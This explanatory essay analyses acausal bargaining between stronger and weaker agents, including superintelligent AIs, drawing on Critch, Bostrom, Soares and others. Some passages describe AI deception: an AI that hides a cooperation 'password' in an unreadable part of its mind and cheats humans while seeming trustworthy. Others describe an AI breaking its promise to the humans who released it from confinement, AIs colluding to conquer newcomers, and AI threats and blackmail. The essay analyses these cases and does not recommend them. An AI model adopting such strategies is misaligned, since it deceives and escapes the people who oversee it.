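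Another objection is that some simulation would be worthwhile even if most of the information came from arguments. The commenter who raises it expects every method to have diminishing returns, so a mixture would work best. Simulations don't have to be nested forever, because an agent can fill in the result of an inner simulation without running it. The possibility of being simulated can also give causal reasoners a reason to cooperate, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a simulator. In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, one participant suggests a stable arrangement in which each civilisation rewards the civilisations it simulates only if it sees them reward the ones they simulate.

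Critch writes in his essay that simulation is not the most efficient way to reach an agreement, which does not rule out using some simulation. In a later discussion, he calls simulations a special case of proofs, since running a program step by step proves what it outputs. In the resource bargain, checking each partner saved (1 − p)x units per partner. Simulation is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when many partners cheat or each receives a lot of help.

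### Merging utility functions

Another commenter asks why civilisations would rely on norms at all. Each could work out what it ultimately values, express this as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. Heinen (2022) describes a similar proposal by the writer Scott Alexander, called "values handshakes", in which artificial intelligences rewrite their own code to adopt the average of all their values. They would then not need many separate trades.

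Critch replies that merging puts a civilisation in a vulnerable position. It has to decide whether to merge, how much, and by what method, and the method matters a great deal. In the resource bargain, maximising the sum of the two utilities with equal weights would make the stronger agent give away all 100 of its units, because each is worth 3 to the weaker agent and only 1 to itself. Maximising the product of their gains, as in Nash's rule, would make it give only 5/3 units.

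An agent might also rewrite itself to have exaggerated preferences so that the merged function favours it. Multiplying its utilities by 1,000 would give it a thousand times as much weight in a sum, but would make no difference under Nash's rule. Critch argues that civilisations need some kind of boundary norms to deal with these problems before they merge. They would also have to check that no group of civilisations could successfully merge against the combined utility function.

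This is a good reason to think that norms would come first, but they could still lead to a merger. The two may also be hard to tell apart, because economic theory implies that parties who bargain perfectly will act as if maximising a single welfare function, with weights that depend on what each party started with. Agents of unequal computing power face a more basic difficulty. An exact merger requires knowing everyone's utility function, and coarse models leave out most of that detail. Serving what cooperators value on average is a rough substitute.

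### A population with alien values

The commenter who asked about merging also pointed out that many civilisations might create AIs with goals nobody intended. These AIs could make up most of the population, which would make its values very hard to guess. Another commenter expects the most aggressively expanding agents to control the most resources.

Critch's visible reply to the first commenter is about merging, but his 2026 essay also offers a response to this worry. He derives norms from what civilisations need to function rather than from their particular tastes. A civilisation that wants staples and one that wants green objects both need stable control over their materials. Strange values would then make it hard to know what to produce for others, but would have less effect on which norms to keep.

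The reviewer is less optimistic. The usual reason to be nice to others is that they will be nice in return, and an agent that faces little threat from others may not find this persuasive. It is also unclear who counts as "others". Humans might not be advanced enough, or they might already count as defectors because of how they treat animals. Most civilisations might even share a norm that no human could guess, such as one against logarithmic spirals.

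Critch accepts that norms do not enforce themselves and strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them. It is a separate question whether a strong agent would have reason to obey a norm it had discovered.

### Could a norm set a price?

Even if all agents follow the same norms, they may not know what to trade or on what terms. Two agents can respect each other's boundaries by having nothing to do with each other. Critch argues in the 2026 essay that "mutually beneficial trade is good" is another norm that distant civilisations could recognise. But in the resource bargain, the trade is mutually beneficial if the stronger agent gives anything between 1/3 of a unit and 3 units. The weaker agent could therefore gain anywhere from almost nothing to almost 8 without either agent breaking the norm.

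Critch deliberately limits his verdicts. By "stealing is bad" he means only that stealing counts against a plan, other things being equal, and he doesn't expect easy agreement about the exceptions. Agents could try to find a price by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stronger agent should give more than 5/3 units. If each question halved the remaining range, nine questions would narrow it to less than 0.01 units. But the later questions would have no obvious answers. Even if the two agents had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each question, they would agree on all nine only about 39 percent of the time.

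A simple rule such as "give one unit for each unit you receive" might be a Schelling point. In the resource bargain, it would give each agent a gain of 2. But if one agent measured units of energy and the other measured units of matter, they would arrive at different exchange rates. Nash's rule doesn't depend on the choice of units, but it requires knowing how much each party would gain, which varies between partners.

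The stronger agent could deal with this variation by offering the same terms to a whole class. Suppose half of its partners can each provide help worth 5 to it, and the other half help worth 1. If it gives each partner 5/3 units, it gains 10/3 from each one in the first group and loses 2/3 on each one in the second, for an average gain of 4/3. This is the same as its gain from a partner whose help is worth 3. The stronger agent doesn't need to know which partners are which, as long as those with more to offer don't refuse in the hope of better terms.

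A norm may be more useful for settling where a bargain starts. If both agents accept that without an agreement each would keep its own resources and leave the other alone, they can measure their gains from the same point. They might still disagree about how to divide those gains, but a small disagreement will not often prevent a trade if the stronger agent usually accepts slightly unfair terms, as it could in the number game.

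## Why would a stronger agent keep a bargain that the weaker cannot check?

A stronger agent that has simulated a weaker one already knows what the weaker one will give, and it gains by giving nothing in return. A weaker agent that expects the stronger one to reciprocate needs to find a reason in the stronger agent's own interests or values, using only a coarse model of that agent.

### An agent that may have a superior

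Even a very strong agent may be weaker than another. Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) bases a bargain on this possibility. A new superintelligence, an AI far more capable than its makers, wakes in a universe 12.8 billion years old and concludes that it is almost certainly not the first. An older one would have an overwhelming lead and probably different goals. The young AI therefore simulates the oldest superintelligence, hoping to negotiate its own surrender. The simulated elder is the oldest by assumption but doesn't know that, so it too spent its first milliseconds negotiating a surrender.

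The elder proposes that whichever agent turns out to be stronger should protect the other's values, as long as this isn't too inconvenient. The stronger agent might blend both sets of values, or leave the weaker one alone in its own star system. If each has an even chance of being the stronger, the rule replaces a 50 percent chance of destruction with near-certain survival.

The same reasoning works at other odds. Suppose an agent expects to meet a stronger agent with probability r and a weaker one otherwise. Good treatment by a stronger agent is worth B to it, and treating a weaker agent well costs it c. If stronger agents are good only to those who are good to agents below them, the policy is worthwhile when

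rB > (1 − r)c.

B only has to exceed c when r is 1/2, but it has to be more than 99 times c when r is 1 percent. That may still be true if B is the value of the agent's survival and c is the value of using one small planet.

The weaker agent needs to know that agents like its partner can't rule out having a superior, and that a superior would reward decent treatment of the weak. It doesn't need to know its partner's rank or code. The belief about rewards is harder to justify, because the superior would have to predict how its inferior treats weaker agents and have some reason to care.

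If every agent knew its rank, the arrangement would fail, starting with the strongest agent. That agent would have no one stronger to please and so no reason to reward the second strongest for sparing the third. The second strongest would then have no reason to spare anyone, and so on down the ranks. Cooperation through joint simulation failed in the same way once the players knew the maximum number of simulations. The argument therefore works only if even the strongest agent is unsure of its rank, but an agent that has explored widely without meeting an equal may no longer be unsure.

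Readers of the story disagreed about how an agent would judge its rank. One argued that after an early burst of growth, an AI can grow only as fast as it reaches new star systems, so a good location may matter more than an early start. An agent then can't infer its strength from its age, which helps the argument. Another suggested destroying every younger rival and every civilisation that might build one, since an agent that nobody had yet destroyed could conclude that it was the oldest. But a third pointed out that a more advanced rival might exist whose light had not yet arrived.

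### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) develops a broader version of the idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. The "cosmic host" is the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in a vast universe, beings who run simulations, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because it could exist in several different ways.

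The host may care about regions it can't reach. It could influence an agent there by making its own actions, in places it controls and the agent cares about, depend on how it predicts the agent will behave. A member might also want the agent to behave well because another member will model the agent and respond to what it finds. A superior could then have a reason to care how its inferior treats third parties, even without sympathy for them.

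Bostrom also gives moral reasons to respect the host's norms. Someone sharing a sleeping compartment with passengers who want the window open may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to insist on closing it. A stronger agent that accepted such reasons would keep its bargains without fearing anyone, but a weaker agent can't assume that its partner accepts them. Bostrom notes that superintelligences could be expected to comply for prudential reasons, but that complying for moral reasons may require moral motivation.

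The norms might favour the strong. Bostrom lists several ways the host could weigh its members' interests, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for the more powerful. In the resource bargain, weighting Nash's rule by resources left the weaker agent with a gain of only 0.08. A stronger agent could follow such a norm fully and still give very little.

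*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post from early 2026, sets out the assumptions behind Bostrom's argument. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, be able to coordinate at scale, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give others a moral or prudential reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each of these five assumptions had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent.

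The post also describes civilisations that would reward nobody. Some might be indifferent to what happens elsewhere, hide for fear of attack, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe made computing more efficient. Even civilisations that met might only be able to verify each other's conduct where their territories touched. A host that relied on prediction instead would need a model good enough to predict how a stronger agent behaves in private, so it would face the same problem as the weaker agent.

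If the host consists of simulators, a stronger agent might behave well in case it is being tested. Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, sees no reason to expect simulators to reward kindness in particular. They might equally reward an agent for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. Soares also thinks a superintelligence could recognise the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation its makers could run. It could test for this by solving problems that need a lot of computation but have answers that are easy to check, such as factoring very large numbers.

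### Insurance taken out before strength is known

A stronger agent may also have settled its policy at a time when it could still have turned out to be the weaker one. The best agreement of this kind in the resource bargain would have made the stronger agent give away everything, but a much smaller promise can be worthwhile too. Suppose two agents are about to compete for 100 units, each has an even chance of winning them all, and each values n units at √n. Without an agreement, each can expect ½ × √100 = 5. If the winner gives the loser 1 unit, each can expect

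½ × √99 + ½ × √1 ≈ 5.47.

Giving up that unit lowers the winner's utility only from 10 to about 9.95. An equal split would give each agent about 7.07.

The gain comes from diminishing returns. One reader of Alexander's story remarked that an AI with a linear goal would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. Such an agent would want the insurance only if each side could use some resources better than the other could, as in the resource bargain. Bostrom thinks human values are easily satisfied, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100.

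This reason can reassure the weaker agent only if it knows that its partner fixed the policy early and took the chance of losing seriously. The stronger agent must believe that the weaker one would have kept the bargain if it had won. It may be able to learn this by simulating the weaker agent, but only if the weaker agent has a definite policy for a situation it will never face.

Once the contest is over, paying brings the winner nothing. The elder in Alexander's story answers a similar worry with the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if the hitchhiker is going to pay on arrival. In town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, but someone who wouldn't pay would still be in the desert. The comparison doesn't quite fit the winner of a contest, because nobody's prediction of its generosity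 helped it to win. The winner's position is closer to counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks for $100 only after the coin has landed the wrong way.

In the discussion of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni distinguishes making a commitment that causes others to expect cooperation, which is useful, from paying in a truly one-shot counterfactual mugging, which only uses resources. DiGiovanni therefore expects selection to work against agents that pay in the one-shot case. This pressure would be weak in a single contest, because the winner no longer has a rival when the payment falls due. But an agent that honoured many smaller bets while it still had competitors would give up resources each time it won one, and might fall behind those that didn't.

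Bostrom concedes that some of the prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed humanity would no longer have. He compares this uncertainty to a "veil of ignorance", behind which self-interested people choose more fairly because they don't know their own position.

The agent that makes the promise may also differ greatly from the one that has to keep it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares a young AI's promise to a four-year-old's. The child may be sincere, but most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at that age. An early policy of keeping bargains protects the weaker agent only if the policy survives all the changes that make the other agent strong.

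### A network of non-interference

The AIs in Alexander's story also agree to spare any planet or civilisation that might produce a superintelligence. The elder insists on this because an earlier AI could otherwise have prevented the elder's own creation. The young AI promises to send no signals or probes to such places and to hide any large engineering works nearby, so that newcomers develop their values without outside influence.

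Armstrong, who discusses the story in a series on acausal trade, points out that the deal isn't strictly acausal, because the young AI is predicting rivals it expects to meet later. By simulating one of them, it has in effect joined a network of AIs that agree not to interfere with one another or with later arrivals. Armstrong describes this agreement as a weaker version of the universal utility function that agents might all adopt if they made deals before knowing whether they would exist.

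Non-interference suits agents with coarse models of each other, because the stronger agent can leave the weaker one alone without knowing what it wants or agreeing on a rate of exchange. The stronger agent gives up only what it would have taken, and the weaker agent gets security but no help. If the agents can't reach each other, the weaker one gains nothing new, since the stronger one couldn't have interfered directly.

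A weak civilisation inside the network couldn't check that the network existed. In the story, the network's hiding explains the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. But a network that hides perfectly looks the same from inside as an empty universe, so seeing no aliens doesn't favour one explanation over the other. The civilisation's survival is some evidence against a nearby conqueror, but not against one that is still on its way.

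### A reputation shared by a whole type

A weaker agent may know nothing about its particular partner but still have a correct belief about stronger agents of that type. If those agents usually cheated, weaker agents would expect it and refuse to help any of them. As in evidential cooperation, a typical stronger agent's decision to cheat would then be correlated with losing the help it hoped to keep.

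Suppose the stronger agent in the resource bargain gives x units and receives help worth 3. Let t be the probability that the weaker agent's help depends on the policy of the stronger agent's type. If the stronger agent keeps the bargain, it gains 3 − x. If it cheats, it gains 3 when the weaker agent helps regardless and nothing otherwise, an average of 3(1 − t). Keeping the bargain is therefore better when t is above x/3. As before, the weaker agent gains on average only if its confidence in its partner's honesty is above 1/(3x).

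| Units the stronger gives | Confidence the weaker needs | Dependence (t) that keeps the stronger honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 1.67 (Nash) | 20% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 13% | 83% |

When the weaker agent asks for less, the stronger agent can stay honest more easily, but the weaker agent must be more confident of that honesty before accepting the bargain.

Weaker agents don't have to catch a stronger one cheating, because they can refuse to cooperate with it if they expect it to cheat. Wei Dai describes a game in which randomly matched players repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each result has a 50 percent chance of becoming public. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 10. Ordinary players can't tell which results will become public, so they cooperate with one another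 to avoid a bad record. A few smart players can tell, and everyone knows who they are. If the smart players defect whenever the result will stay secret, an ordinary player who cooperates with them can expect ½ × 2 + ½ × (−10) = −4, and does better to defect every time. The smart players then get 0 from each game with an ordinary player, instead of the 2 that ordinary players get from each other.

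Yudkowsky argued that smart players would foresee this and cooperate in secret rounds too. Dai replied that if weaker players can't simulate the smart ones, their expectations don't depend on what the smart ones decide, so a smart player loses nothing by defecting. About fifteen years later, Yudkowsky explained that the weaker players he had in mind could simulate the smart ones accurately, except that they couldn't work out which rounds were secret. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much the weaker players know.

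Dai's objection applies to many coarse models. The weaker agent's belief must be correct, and it must also be one that the agent would not have held if the type had a different policy. Experience of many members of the type would satisfy this condition, but separated agents have none. A general argument that honesty is advantageous wouldn't satisfy it, because the weaker agent could find it convincing even if the type were dishonest.

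### Cheating only those who cannot tell

Soares says a stronger agent should defect when the other party will cooperate whatever the agent does, as in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Logical decision theory, a name for functional decision theory and its relatives, recommends cooperation only when the agent gets more of what it wants by cooperating. On this view, a weak agent that trusts its partner without understanding it is in the same position as the rock.

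The answer could change if other agents care how the rock fares. In Soares's example, 10 percent of opponents are rocks, and 90 percent cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with rocks. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 2 from each opponent. One that exploits the rocks gets 3 from each rock and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Cooperating with rocks is better as long as they make up less than half the population. Soares adds that the result depends on how much wealth each group controls, and he doubts that the wealthy would punish the exploitation of rocks.

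A stronger agent might also treat capable partners well and cheat only the rest. Soares imagines an AI that hides something like a password in a part of its mind too complicated for humans to understand. Another superintelligence can read the password, so it knows that the AI will cooperate with anyone able to read it. To humans the AI's mind looks mostly trustworthy, and the AI cheats them. The 2025 supplement compares such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics but cheats anyone who looks gullible. If a working car is worth $10,000, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000, a buyer who can't tell them apart should buy only if the car has more than an 80 percent chance of working, but a salesman who can spot such buyers will bring them the broken cars.

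This strategy works only if weaker agents don't expect it. One that does can refuse to trade with any mind it can't fully read, and the stronger agent then gains nothing from the strategy. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a stronger agent with a hidden rule for cheating gets 3 instead of 2 from each naive partner, but 1 instead of 2 from each wary one. The rule then benefits the stronger agent only if naive partners outnumber wary ones. Soares grants that extra complexity would deter some partners, and doesn't know how much of it would be best for the stronger agent.

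Wariness protects the weaker agent from loss, but it doesn't produce a trade. According to Soares, a stronger agent has less incentive to make itself understandable than to seem understandable while planning to cheat, and a weak agent may not be able to tell the difference.

### The power to retaliate

Another objection is that respect for the weak depends on whether they can fight back. One critic of Critch's essay on acausal norms argues that humans respect one another's boundaries because nobody can cross them without a damaging fight, and that this would no longer hold between humans and a far stronger AI.

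The 2025 supplement cites historical evidence for this: the treaties that European colonists made with Native American peoples and broke once those peoples could no longer resist. It compares the colonists to players in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game of exactly ten rounds, a player can safely defect in the tenth because the other player has no later round in which to respond. Concern for their reputation with others did not stop the colonists either.

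However, the supplement also mentions colonial powers that mostly kept their agreements and rulers who rewarded foreign supporters generously. It attributes such honesty to evolution, because natural selection could more easily give people a general distaste for cheating than an instinct to be honest only when their reputation was at stake. People therefore keep some promises that don't benefit them. This is good evidence about humans, but a mind with a different origin might be honest only when it benefited from honesty.

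Agents that never come into contact can't retaliate by force, but they can't conquer each other either. A weaker agent that distrusts a distant partner can keep its unit of resources and spend it at home, whereas the peoples whose treaties were broken could not keep their land. The weaker agent's only sanction is to withhold help, which can work as well as retaliation if the stronger agent expects it. But once the stronger agent has simulated its partner and seen that the help is coming, it no longer has reason to fear this sanction.

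### Newcomers outside the norm

Strong civilisations might keep their agreements with one another and still exclude the weak. One reader of Alexander's story objected to the clause that protects civilisations before they build an AI. An AI considering the agreement already exists, so nothing it does can prevent its own creation. If it conquers a civilisation that hasn't yet built an AI, that civilisation's AI will never exist to punish it. Existing AIs might therefore make peace among themselves and conquer everyone else, which the reader compared to firms colluding to keep competitors out of a market.

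The clause makes more sense as a policy the agent chooses as if it didn't yet know whether it would exist. It then depends, like the insurance argument, on the agent's willingness to keep its commitment once it knows the outcome. Bostrom offers a different reason for protecting newcomers. The host may want young civilisations to build superintelligence, because a cooperative one could become a valuable trading partner and help to uphold the host's norms. This reason would give less protection to a civilisation with poor prospects, or one likely to produce a quarrelsome AI, because it rests on what the civilisation might become.

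The 2026 post on the cosmic host suggests that norms could come in layers, some applying only among the most powerful civilisations and others to less advanced ones like Earth. In its account, the parties to a norm expect one another to comply, and each has some reason to. A rule that holds only because the stronger party can impose it with almost no effort is domination instead. Rules that the strong made for newcomers could easily be domination, and the strong could then change them whenever it suited them.

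Critch concludes that the existence of acausal norms is not enough to prevent atrocities or human extinction, because humans often treat each other badly even though they are familiar with many of the same norms. He agreed with a commenter who argued that humanity is too unprepared for these norms to matter much while it is creating advanced AI.

### How small a payment would be enough?

Soares argues mainly against the hope that an AI indifferent to humans would give them a share of the universe because they had let it out of confinement. Suppose the humans would release the AI in return for a fraction f of everything it later controls. Let t be the probability that their decision depends on whether the AI would honor the bargain. An AI that would honor it is released and keeps 1 − f, while one that would cheat is released with probability 1 − t and keeps everything. Honoring the bargain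 is therefore better for the AI if t is greater than f.

If f is 1/2, the humans need a better than even chance that their decision depends on whether the AI will actually keep the bargain. Soares thinks their chance would be far lower. Someone who guesses that an AI has a 50 percent chance of keeping the bargain, and releases it because an expected quarter of the universe sounds good, would also have released an AI that looked the same but was going to cheat. Soares adds that people able to verify such a bargain could probably build an AI that was kind unconditionally. This last point doesn't apply to distant traders, who have no say in how their partners are built.

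A single star system is a much smaller request. Soares estimates that, before refusing it, the AI would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence that the humans' decision did not depend on its own, leaving a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10²² that it did. He thinks a superintelligence could become that certain, for instance by studying records of what the humans examined and seeing that they looked in the wrong place.

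Some critics accept Soares's argument about large shares but think it fails to rule out a share of between a millionth and a trillionth, because other parties might offer the AI something in return. If humans had a 1 percent chance of building an AI that shared their values, they might, in the histories where they succeeded, give something to the goals of the AIs that would otherwise have won. An AI that won might give human values a share of around 1 percent in return. Soares objects that distant benefactors could do more good with the same resources in places where friendly agents are already in control, and would have many other uses for them. He allows that kind aliens might trade with the AI for a small human refuge or for stored records of human minds, but humans would then survive because of the aliens' compassion rather than the AI's decision theory.

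The share is tiny only compared with all the AI stands to gain from its release. In an ordinary acausal trade, the stronger agent gains much less from being trusted. Under Nash's rule in the resource bargain, the stronger agent has a reason to be honest only if there is more than a 56 percent chance that the weaker agent's help depends on the stronger agent's policy. This threshold is the same however much the stronger agent owns.

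## Does being unable to model a threat protect the weaker agent?

A stronger agent that wants the weaker one's help could threaten it instead of offering something in return. It can simulate the weaker agent to learn what that agent fears and when it would give in. But the weaker agent may have only a vague idea of who is threatening it and what they want, which makes threats less useful, just as it makes promises hard to trust.

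### Threats, warnings and offers

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a declaration that the speaker will respond to another's act in a way the speaker would then clearly prefer not to. A landowner who says they will shoot a trespasser is making a threat, whereas one who says they will call the police is giving what Schelling calls a warning, because they would want to call the police anyway.

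One can distinguish a threat from an act of ordinary self-interest by asking what the other party would do if it expected to have no influence on anyone. A commenter on Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank would do this to recover its money even if it expected no change in the owner's behaviour, so an owner who ignores the warning will lose the house.

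The philosopher Robert Nozick's test, whether a proposal leaves someone worse off than usual, isn't enough to distinguish a threat from an offer. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off but is only making a poorer offer.

In the resource bargain, the stronger agent gives 5/3 units if the weaker gives its one unit, and otherwise keeps everything. It would also keep everything if it had never thought of trading, so this is an offer. If it planned to use some of its own resources to destroy something the weaker agent values, that would be a threat. Hard bargaining can also involve a threat, because an agent that insists on the best possible terms is threatening to turn down other trades it would rather accept.

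### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who has obtained the agent's code and can predict its behaviour perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

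| Agent's policy | What the researcher does | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Releases the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse | Keeps the virus back | Nothing |

An agent that decides after the virus is out will pay, because paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but doesn't release it against an agent that would refuse. Causal decision theory recommends paying once the virus is out, although it also recommends building agents that refuse.

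An agent that chooses policies avoids this trap. When it sees the virus, it still follows the policy that would have been best to choose in advance. Soares and Fallenstein explain that it acts as if it couldn't tell whether the virus is real or only part of the researcher's prediction.

The agent can deter the researcher without being certain to refuse. Suppose the researcher cares only about the average result and expects the agent to pay with probability π. Releasing the virus is then profitable only if 100π is greater than 150(1 − π), that is, if π is above 60 percent. A risk-averse researcher would need to be more confident that the agent will pay.

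### When the blackmailer has the original code

In "retro blackmail", the researcher obtains the agent's original code, and the agent can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The agent would do well to rewrite itself to refuse the blackmail. The researcher could predict this from the original code and would not release the virus.

A causal reasoner would never rewrite itself to refuse payment, even if it had the chance before the researcher obtained the code. The researcher predicts what a separate instance of the agent, run from the original code, would do. A causal reasoner thinks that rewriting itself can't affect that instance, and so can't change the prediction. If the researcher expects payment, the virus will come anyway, and an agent that refuses to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If the agent is certain that the prediction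 is based on an unchanged version, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

Choosing policies doesn't solve this problem if the agent still compares them by their causal effects. To refuse, the agent must also treat its decision as linked to the one the researcher predicts, just as cooperating copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma treat their decisions as linked.

The weaker agent cannot causally influence a distant threatener's prediction either. But unlike the researcher, the threatener cannot receive a payment or see whether the agent has complied. A causal reasoner would therefore see no point in giving in, unless it thought it might be inside the threatener's simulation. Distant threats are more dangerous to an agent that treats its choices as linked to those of others but has no policy of refusing.

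Another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples shows how such an agent can lose money even when nobody threatens it. The agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay if a message asked it for $100 million. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains this procedure to the agent.

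An evidential reasoner pays because paying would be good evidence that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. An agent that would pay receives the message 99.6 percent of the time and loses about $100.2 million on average, including the cost of scandals, while an agent that would refuse loses only $0.6 million, all of it from scandals. Even an evidential reasoner would choose to refuse if it settled its policy before any message arrived.

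### A threat that the target cannot model

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that weakness can be an advantage. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home, and a threat of mutual destruction won't deter an opponent who can't understand it. In a later example, one man with a gun and six bullets holds up twenty others. They could make him surrender by threatening to rush him together, but not if he speaks only a foreign language and can't understand them.

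Because the agents have never been in contact, the weaker one can receive a threat only by working out for itself who might be threatening it, what they want and what they would do if it refused. From a coarse model, it may infer that some distant agents make threats, but these agents could want opposite things, so giving in to one might provoke another.

The weaker agent's ignorance also affects the stronger agent's incentives. Once the weaker agent has refused, carrying out the threat only uses up resources. The stronger agent therefore needs the weaker one to be more likely to comply if the threat is real. Let a be the probability of compliance if the stronger agent would carry out its threat, and b the probability if it would not. If compliance is worth G to the stronger agent and carrying out the threat costs it K, a policy of carrying it out is worthwhile when

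(a − b)G > (1 − a)K.

If the weaker agent cannot tell a real threat from an empty one, it responds to both in the same way, so a policy of carrying out threats can only leave the stronger agent worse off. The stronger agent therefore has no reason to carry out its threats, though the weaker agent's ignorance also gives it a reason to break its promises.

In the resource bargain, the weaker agent's single unit is worth 3 to the stronger agent. Suppose the stronger agent loses 1 by carrying out a threat, and the weaker agent would comply 10 percent of the time if the threat were real and 9 percent of the time if it were not. Carrying out threats then gains the stronger agent 0.03 on average and loses it 0.9. But if compliance were worth a million times what the stronger agent loses by carrying out the threat, a difference of one in a million between the two compliance rates would be enough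 to make carrying out threats worthwhile. The weaker agent's ignorance is therefore less reliable protection when the stronger agent has a lot to gain and loses very little by punishing it.

The threatener must also know about this ignorance before committing to the threat. As Schelling points out, being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the threatener is already committed, and both sides then lose. An agent that can simulate the weaker one will know beforehand that its threat would have no effect, while an agent with only a coarse model may not. Being unable to model a threat therefore protects the weaker agent better against good predictors than against poor ones.

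### How much refusal requires

Samin recommends refusing any threat from an agent whose payoffs are completely unknown. A weak agent can adopt this policy because it only has to recognise a threat, not model the threatener. The policy is also simple enough for a stronger agent to predict.

Being easy to read can help an agent resist threats. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. This disposition may be worth acquiring because the threatener can see it.

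But Parfit thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. Ignoring a real bomb threat might be an example. An agent that accepted this view might give in when a threat arrived, and a good predictor would foresee this. Its policy of refusal would then fail to protect it.

An agent that knows the threatener's payoffs can do better than always refusing. It can sometimes give in, as long as it does so too rarely for the threat to be profitable. In Samin's version of Chicken, the fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if they crash. If the other driver swerves 97 percent of the time, refusing to swerve yields

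0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the fair outcome.

In the blackmail case, the agent could pay slightly less than 60 percent of the time. A researcher who cared about the average result would still have no reason to release the virus. If someone released it anyway, the agent would lose about $120 million on average instead of $150 million.

To set this policy, the agent has to know what the crash would cost the researcher. If it cost only $50 million, releasing the virus would be profitable whenever the agent paid more than a third of the time, so paying 59 percent of the time would encourage blackmail. An agent with only a rough model of the threatener must therefore pay less often, or never, and accept a larger loss if it is threatened anyway.

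### When refusal fails

Some threateners may act regardless of what they expect the target to do. Suppose a fraction u of researchers would release the virus whether or not they expected payment, while the rest would release it only if they did. An agent that always pays loses $100 million per researcher, and one that always refuses loses an average of $150 million × u per researcher. Refusing is better if u is below two-thirds.

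A commenter on Samin's post points out that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car, so threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replies that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that someone set rolling to influence the agent. This is sensible, but it requires the agent to know where the boulder came from. A weak agent may not be able to tell a stronger agent's disguised threat from an ordinary hazard.

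To frighten others, a threatener might also punish agents that refuse its demands. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) adds to the Prisoner's Dilemma a third option that leaves both players with −100. Yudkowsky argues that nobody would have a reason to use it against a rock, because a rock can't respond to threats. A rational agent should therefore be able to do at least as well as a rock, if only by ignoring threats too. The post objects that a threatener might destroy the occasional rock to show its other victims that ignoring threats won't save them.

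With the payoffs used earlier, punishing a rock that always defects would reduce the threatener's payoff by 101, from 1 to −100. The threatener gains 2 from each other victim that gives in but would otherwise defect, so punishing one rock is worthwhile only if it makes at least 51 such victims give in. Distant agents would never see the punishment, so it could affect them only if they predicted it.

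The threatener may ignore the target's policy, just as the target ignores the threat. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that an agent cannot assume others will adapt to its policy when it refuses to adapt to theirs. If each side ignores the other's commitments, they are again playing Chicken, and each may hold firm because it expects the other to give way. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks choosing policies in advance does not guarantee that they will.

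An agent may also mistake an offer or a warning for a threat. If the weaker agent in the resource bargain refused the stronger one's offer for this reason, it would miss out on the gain of 4 it would receive under Nash's rule. An agent needs very little knowledge of the threatener to follow a policy of refusing threats, but it may need considerably more to identify threats correctly.

### Making threats less harmful

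The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering, thinks strategic threats by powerful AIs, or by people using AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* gives an example in which two AIs each commit a successor to demanding 60 percent of some resource. If neither can check the other's commitment in time, they may end up with incompatible demands.

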